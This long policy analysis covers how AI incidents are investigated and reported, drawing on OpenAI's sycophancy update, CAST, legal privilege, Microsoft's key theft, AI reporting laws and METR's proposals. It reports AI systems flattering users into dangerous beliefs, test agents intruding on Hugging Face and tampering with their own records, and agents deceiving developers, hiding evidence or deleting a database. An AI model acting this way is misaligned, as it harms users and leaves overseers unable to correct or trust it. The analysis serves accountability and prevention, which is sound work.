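*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) draws on much better records, because the incidents came from Wu's own personal assistant system. In each of the 22 post-mortems, Wu looks for a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. In one case, the trigger was a malformed character that made a request fail. The amplifier was a logging function that put error messages where there should have been notes for the next model to summarise. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis"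 that had never happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Every automated test had passed, so nothing warned the user. The most important repair was a short change that sent error messages somewhere else.

Wu reports that every repeated failure followed a fix that had addressed only the trigger. This supports looking for causes beyond the trigger, but the evidence comes from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude and without independent reviewers. The study also covered only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, which partly explains why people reading the output caught about 70% of them and the unit tests caught almost none.

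In the sycophancy update, OpenAI's A/B test acted as a concealer, because its good result gave the people approving the launch a reason to go ahead.

### CAST on a hospital algorithm

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents as failures of control, to an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict future insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score.

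Walsh and Schulker list each controller's responsibility, its role in the loss and why it acted as it did. The engineers knew little about the social context and had no better measure of need. The administrators approved a model they couldn't inspect. Neither group received feedback on how well the algorithm worked in use. Doctors could have corrected the algorithm's choices, but they trusted it and had a similar bias, so giving them the final say might not have helped. The recommendations include having the algorithm predict the number of active chronic illnesses instead of costs.

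ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks, like those insurance costs, are easy to collect, usually related to what the developer wants, and misleading about some of the people who most need help.

Investigators can also use Leveson's ideas before an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines each part of a control structure for ways people could lose control of an AI system.

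### What two reviews find missing

Sidhu and colleagues compared rules and proposals for handling AI incidents and found that these differ on what counts as an incident. Some include near misses, while the European Union's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. No widely used system collects near misses. The researchers also ask companies to preserve records of approvals and of how staff can escalate a concern, along with technical logs. The reports they propose would label each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Most of the post-mortems discussed so far would be easier to judge if they used these labels.

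Kroll and colleagues focus more on organisations. They list six lessons that past disasters should have taught, among them that companies underestimate risks, reward speed, discourage bad news and shift responsibility onto users. They say that AI companies mistake good benchmark results for safety and that "safety review lacks veto power". They also want traceability, meaning that an investigator can follow a system's behaviour back to the decisions behind it. Programmers' tools automatically record every change to the code, but usually nobody records as carefully why the goals changed.

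Their evidence comes mainly from disasters, so each of these failings is a question to ask about OpenAI and not yet a finding.

### The hazard and the constraint that failed

The following analysis assumes the published facts about the sycophancy update are correct. CAST begins with the loss, which here is harm to people who acted on false or dangerous beliefs. The hazard is that ChatGPT encourages such beliefs in someone who relies on its advice.

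Two constraints should have prevented this: ChatGPT must disagree with users when accuracy or their welfare requires it, and OpenAI must not release a version until someone has checked that it does. OpenAI had published a rule against flattery, which roughly covers the first, but it had no equivalent of the second. OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and that it used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. A new version could therefore break the rule on flattery and still pass every test required for launch.

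In a rough sketch of the control structure, executives set goals for the teams that build ChatGPT. Reward designers turn those goals into training signals, which shape the model. Users read its replies, and their clicks go to both the reward designers and the A/B tests. Test designers and hands-on testers report to whoever approves the launch. Some users also write directly to executives, and regulators can demand information from the company.

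The responsibilities in the table are inferred from these roles. The next two columns give what OpenAI or Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, except for entries marked "unknown".

| Who | Responsibility | Information available | Action taken | Question for an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Decide whether to trust a reply | A post by Altman saying the update had improved ChatGPT's "intelligence and personality" | Trial users liked HH and returned more often; many others complained after the launch | What did people who followed its advice think of it a month later? |
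| Reward designers | Choose signals that encourage the intended behaviour | Each change had looked beneficial alone. Unknown: whether they knew which replies the clicks favoured | Added the thumbs signal | Who examined the signal before training began, and what did they look for? |
| Test designers | Check new versions against OpenAI's rules | The rule on flattery, and research on related behaviour | Ran tests that looked good but did not measure sycophancy | Who decided which rules needed a launch test? |
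| Hands-on testers | Notice what the tests miss | Their own conversations with HH | Reported that it felt off; employees say they also discussed sycophancy on Slack | What exactly did they write, and who received it? |
| Launch approvers | Release a version or hold it back | Good test and trial results, and the testers' unease. Unknown: whether they saw the Slack discussion | Released HH | What result would have made them wait? |
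| Executives | Set goals and pass warnings on | Strange emails from users in March, and figures on how often people returned | Altman asked lieutenants to look into the emails. Unknown: what they found | Who was responsible for the emails when HH launched? |
| Regulators | Require companies to control serious risks | Unknown: whether OpenAI told any authority about the update | Unknown: whether any authority acted before the launch | Who could have demanded the test results, and on what grounds? |

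### Why the launch may have seemed reasonable

Investigators using CAST ask what each person believed at the time. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Someone who thought of ChatGPT mainly as a tool for work would probably have seen flattery as annoying rather than dangerous.

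But in 2020, OpenAI's researchers had already looked into Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology, and found distressed users who had come to depend on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". An investigator should find out whether anyone told the people who designed ChatGPT's launch tests about the Replika findings.

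Published accounts also leave open whether the people who approved the launch knew about the March emails to Altman. OpenAI's investigations team was reading some conversations that spring, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

The testers may have had the same difficulty as Columbia's engineers, whose request for photographs managers saw as a technical wish. If the testers' complaint reached the approvers only as unease about tone, it could have looked like a matter of taste. OpenAI could check this by reading the messages, and could also look up what testers had said about the five major updates it had released since May 2024. If they had disliked several that turned out fine, discounting them this time was more understandable.

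Investigators can answer all of these questions without judging whether OpenAI wanted its users to become dependent. They do need to know which figures the approvers saw, because the same figures could lead to the same decision next time.

A regulator might still not hear about a similar update. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's reporting law, whose definition New York has adopted, covers the theft of model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control. Flattery doesn't fit any of these categories well. The European rules could apply if the flattery led, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, but someone would first have to establish that link.

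### Which of OpenAI's fixes survive?

An analysis using these methods would keep much of OpenAI's own list of changes. Sycophancy tests would give the people approving a launch information they lacked. Treating bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch would add the constraint that was missing. Announcing even subtle updates, with their known limitations, would give users some warning.

Other fixes need to be more specific. OpenAI promised to value hands-on testing more, but a promise like that is easy to forget when the numbers look good. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, because permission to raise them isn't enough. Their example is site reliability engineering, in which managers decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate before they delay new features. OpenAI could decide in advance which objections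 from testers stop a launch, and who may overrule them.

The promised early trials with volunteers would help only if OpenAI measured something new. Volunteers probably like ChatGPT already, and their thumbs-up clicks would have the same weakness as everyone else's.

CAST would not have led to the fix OpenAI promised in its first post, letting users choose a personality, because a person who wants agreement can pick whichever personality agrees most. The fix also had a side effect, as the reward signal for one of the personalities, Nerdy, later spread mentions of goblins through ChatGPT.

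The analysis adds four corrective actions:

- Include at least one launch test that measures something training did not reward, such as experts' ratings of how candidly the model responds to bad plans.
- Ask a sample of users weeks later what came of the advice. OpenAI's first post promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a satisfied user can still hold a dangerous belief, so the company should measure welfare separately.
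- Send reports of disturbing conversations to the people who approve launches, and name someone who must answer them.
- Test the old version before restoring it. OpenAI went back to GG, which Altman himself had apparently found too sycophantic.

OpenAI could define success in advance. For example, the share of bad plans that ChatGPT endorses should fall after the first change and stay low through later updates.

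Some further fixes depend on facts that only the company has.

| Unknown fact | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the approvers know that testers were worried about sycophancy? | Limit when good trial results can overrule testers | Give testers a direct way to reach the approvers |
| Had anyone linked the March emails to ChatGPT's flattery before the launch? | Delay personality updates while such an investigation is open | Have someone compare users' reports with planned updates |
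| Did a growth target influence the decision? | Take the final decision away from people responsible for the target | Look elsewhere first, since changing the target would not have stopped this launch |
| Could anyone outside the product team have delayed HH? | Ask why they didn't | Give someone that power |

Without these answers, OpenAI could easily choose the wrong fix. Letting testers raise objections directly with the approvers would achieve little if the approvers had already read those objections and launched anyway.

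### Where the methods fit AI badly

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. The analysis above mostly supports them, because it deals with warnings, tests and decisions, which exist in any industry, but the model itself is harder to analyze this way.

CAST explains a person's action by what that person knew and was trying to do. Nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should praise a soggy cereal cafe, so investigators have no designer to ask about that choice. Walsh and Schulker could treat the hospital algorithm as a controller and explain its behavior simply, because its developers had trained it to predict costs and it did. GPT-4o's flattery is harder to explain because its training combined several signals, and more than one could have contributed. Interpretability tools may not show which ones did. *AIs’ threat to national security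 can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal for government investigations, warned that these tools could not yet reliably explain why an AI system gave a particular output. CAST can lead an investigator to the thumbs signal, but measuring its effect would still take an experiment such as retraining, which is possible with an AI model in a way that repeating the shuttle's flight was not for the Columbia board.

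Accident methods also usually begin with one event in one place. OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when it withdrew the update. If the update dangerously encouraged one user in 100,000 each week, a rate invented for illustration, that would be 5,000 people. A week-long trial with 10,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such user, and OpenAI would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance. Even if a trial did include one, average ratings would probably hide the case. The same reply can also be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, so no fault tree could list every setting in which flattery could do harm. The constraint therefore has to become a tolerable rate, which someone has to choose, with extra tests for the people most at risk.

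Finally, a failure can come back in another form. Redesigning a valve leaves the rest of the aircraft unchanged, but retraining a model can change its behaviour in unintended ways. A new version might stop praising bad business plans and still agree with a user's delusions late in a long conversation. Even without retraining, Wu found that silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, each time in a new form. The existing checks would have fully prevented none of the first 15 incidents, although the checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

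After each retraining, a developer therefore needs to repeat its old tests and write new ones for the same hazard. It also needs to decide how to count failures, since Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If OpenAI treated praise for bad plans and agreement with delusions as unrelated problems, it could record a successful fix for the first while the second continued. Counting both as breaches of the same constraint would show that the constraint was still failing.

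## Why do published accounts stop where they do, and what would push them further?

OpenAI could look up most of the facts missing from its account of the sycophancy update. Developers have several reasons for leaving such facts out, some of them good. They are justified in withholding the details of an attack until everyone has fixed the flaw it used. OpenAI removed information about how it trained the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Many first accounts have gaps because developers wrote them in a hurry, and this is probably true of OpenAI's first disclosure of that intrusion.

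None of these reasons explains why a company would leave out its staff's reasoning, such as why on-call staff let a test continue or why a manager overruled testers. Describing those decisions would rarely help a hacker or a competitor, but a public admission could help someone suing the company. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses the company's public statements against it.

People who write post-mortems usually work for those whose decisions they would have to describe. This probably shortens many accounts, but it is hard to prove because outsiders rarely see drafts. There is better evidence about the effect of lawsuits.

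### What lawyers keep off paper

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, with exceptions for confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and for material prepared because of expected litigation. A hacked company therefore often has an outside lawyer hire the technical investigators, so it can argue that their findings are protected too.

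For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the effects of this arrangement through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. Many said recent rulings, including one in 2020 against the bank Capital One, had made them less confident of keeping such reports out of court. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

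Recommendations are a particular worry. One lawyer described telling investigators to leave their nine suggested improvements out of the report. If the client adopted only three and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list would help anyone who sued the client.

The lawyers replied that they pass on advice orally, and that written recommendations are often boilerplate meant to sell more services. But investigators pointed out that staff leave, and that technical managers use written findings to get funding for repairs.

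Several lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the company had defended itself well. In a made-up example, 20 of 100 hacked companies had good security and 80 had poor security. If lawyers allow reports on half of the well-defended companies and 5% of the others, there will be ten reports on the first group and four on the second. Someone who read all 14 would conclude that 71% of victims had good security, when only 20% did.

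Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews can't show how common a practice is, but lawyers still have the same incentive. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, says courts have "increasingly chipped away" at the protection. It warns that circulating a report widely can make it look like an ordinary business document, and that sharing privileged material with an insurer can forfeit the privilege. A company that follows this advice will keep its report from many of the people who could learn from it.

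The study doesn't cover AI developers, some of which have published admissions that a cautious lawyer would presumably have advised against. Still, its findings make it worth asking about any AI post-mortem whether the company has a fuller internal account and whether a lawyer decided what went into it.

### Microsoft's explanation of a stolen key

The clearest comparison between a company's account and an outsider's also comes from cybersecurity. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had obtained one of the digital keys Microsoft uses to certify that someone has logged in, and used it to forge logins.

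On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the results of its major technical investigations. It said a system crash in 2021 had left the key in a file of diagnostic data, which was then moved to a less protected network. The hackers had most probably used an engineer's account to take the file from there.

Microsoft had never found a file containing the key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to study major hacks. Microsoft realised its mistake soon after publishing and admitted it to the Board in November, but did not correct the post until March 2024. Until then, its customers could believe that it had found and fixed the flaw. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board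 asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged information.

The Board couldn't establish how the hackers got the key either, but it explained why the key still worked. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts give access to government ones. The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence.

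The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Culture is a vague cause, but the decision to stop replacing keys is specific and passes the counterfactual test, because a retired key would have been useless in 2023. The Board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, so the weakness was not simply normal for the industry. That evidence came partly from Google, Amazon and Oracle, competitors describing their own practices.

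As with the Starliner capsule, investigators could identify organisational causes without knowing exactly what had happened technically, and Microsoft could have done the same. Its president told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to security.

The Board had no power to compel evidence and depended on Microsoft's cooperation, which the Board described as full. It also had no protection from a change of government. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Board's members, who were then investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies.

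### How aviation protects candour

The NTSB has a firmer legal basis than the Cyber Safety Review Board had. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In practice, this covers the agency's analysis and its statement of probable cause, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. So an airline can help the NTSB work out why a plane crashed without worrying that a jury will read the agency's conclusions.

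A second protection covers mistakes that don't end in a crash. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report them in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. NASA runs the system, so pilots don't have to report to the aviation regulator, which could suspend their licences. The regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, though this doesn't apply to crimes or accidents.

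These protections make it harder to hold people responsible. A family suing over a crash must pay its own experts to establish what the NTSB may already have concluded, and a pilot who made a dangerous mistake can escape a penalty. Aviation rules reduce this problem by keeping the facts available, so the family can use the factual reports and the regulator can act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

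Giving AI developers the same protection without also requiring them to release the facts would be riskier. The NTSB takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders after a crash, whereas an AI developer holds the transcripts, training data and staff messages after a failure. If the law shielded the developer's analysis and also let it withhold those records, victims could have less evidence than they do now.

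Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise for hacked companies. Material from an investigation would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but the company would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for AI failures could require a dated record of test results, training changes and approvals, while keeping confidential what staff told investigators about their own mistakes.

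### What the rules require AI developers to explain

By late 2026, developers of the most capable models faced one European reporting regime and two American state laws, and several had made commitments to the White House. The European Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share the definition of a reportable incident that Sidhu and colleagues describe.

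| Rule or commitment | When it applies | Causes or facts? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | After a serious incident, with a first report due in 2 to 15 days and a final one within 60 days of resolving it | Causes: a root cause analysis | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Facts: the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model | State officials; the public gets anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
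| RAISE Act | Within 72 hours of establishing that such an incident occurred, from January 2027 | Facts: a similar short description | State officials |
| White House commitments | Six companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Neither, as announced: the standards concern internal controls | Not yet clear |

Only the European code explicitly requires companies to report causes, and even then a company could probably stop fairly early in the chain of causes. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. Those factors could include the behavior that training rewarded. But the code doesn't specifically require a company to say who approved a launch or what they knew.

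The American laws also cover few incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion killed or injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and that clause excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and some agents tampered with their own records, so OpenAI and California could reasonably disagree about whether the law applied.

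The auditors may be more useful than the short state reports. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own launch rules could find a weak rule before it contributes to a failure. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and checking a procedure is different from explaining why it failed on a particular day.

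### METR's plan for outside investigations

METR published a more demanding proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI first disclosed the intrusion. It wants companies to log incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. In May, METR had documented 44 such incidents, partly using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

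According to The Decoder, the investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed as they went along. They would also ask whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for causes:

- Did particular reinforcement learning runs reward the behaviour?
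- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably address the root causes?

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce what it did. They would need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests testing the effect of removing part of the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR would allow a narrower first report to give the public the basic facts sooner.

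METR (2026) had much less access than this at OpenAI, and may not get all of it at Anthropic either.

METR's proposed questions cover the technical mechanism, the safeguards and the training incentive well, but as The Decoder describes them, none is directly about management decisions. Interviews could fill that gap, but investigators could answer every question about the July intrusion without explaining why OpenAI restarted its tests. The proposal would therefore work best alongside an inquiry into the people involved.

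Any such investigation also depends on records that the models can't alter. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as other critical security systems, because agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### What the Senate could find out

The inquiries that began that autumn could cover the human decisions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September and called its leaders' decisions "reckless". He sent Altman 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate demands for information from senators of both parties.

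At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had been observed to do (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The senators could learn a good deal about the agents from METR, but they couldn't question Altman about OpenAI's decisions.

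Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that Congress should examine systemic failures to work toward meaningful regulation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, doubt that any existing agency has both the authority and the expertise to do this, though some have one or the other. They want a federal body that has technical staff, can compel documents and testimony, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. The disbanded Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel evidence. Even with that power, a new body could be slow, and it would need some protection from the next administration.

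At the hearing, Hawley also proposed a rule for liability: "if you break it, you pay for it". Whether more liability would make companies more secretive depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. Suppose an AI failure causes $10 million of damage. If the plaintiff must prove carelessness, the chance of winning might be 30% without an internal account of the warnings that staff ignored, and 80% with one. Publishing the account would then cost the company $5 million on average. If the company must pay for the damage even if it wasn't careless, the plaintiff might have a 90% chance either way, and publishing would cost nothing extra. The company would pay more overall, which would give it a stronger reason to prevent failures. It might still hide especially reckless decisions, because these can lead to punitive damages.

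Lawsuits can also bring out facts that a post-mortem omits. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group could demand records of who approved the 7 July restart. Meanwhile, the suit gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to advise against publishing the review of its processes that was unfinished in August.

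### Could insurers demand better explanations?

Insurers can demand an explanation without a new law by refusing to pay a claim until they get one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving AI. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in a bigger role for insurers, but the argument is reasonable. Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and AI agents change too quickly for those records to be a good guide. An insurer that knows why an agent failed can judge whether the next version is likely to fail the same way.

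Insurers seem to overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

The record in cybersecurity is discouraging, however. In the interviews about hacked companies, lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to insist on having no written report. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, also examined how insurers and lawyers shape these investigations. An insurer that covers lawsuits bears the cost of a damaging report, while much of the benefit goes to other companies and their insurers. A requirement for forensic reports could therefore fail unless many insurers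 adopted it together and the law protected reports shared with them.

Trout and colleagues partly address this by proposing an incident database that insurers would share. They also want the government to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, under rules modelled on American ones for hacked companies. Those American rules cover an incident's nature, scope, timing and effect on the business, so a close copy would produce more facts without necessarily explaining the causes. Trout and colleagues also suggest a voluntary, anonymised reporting system based on aviation's. It could collect near misses, although Ezell and colleagues warn that voluntary databases tend to lack sensitive evidence such as an agent's chain of thought.

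Insurers may also have the least influence where it is most needed, over the companies that train the models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures by model providers from ordinary policies for now, because a fault in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. An insurer could then demand a report from a car rental software firm whose agent deleted its database, but not from the company that trained the model. For the largest risks, they suggest a mutual insurer for the leading AI developers. Its members would pay for each other's failures, so they would have good reason to ask what caused them. But they would also be competitors, and might be reluctant to show each other how they train their models.
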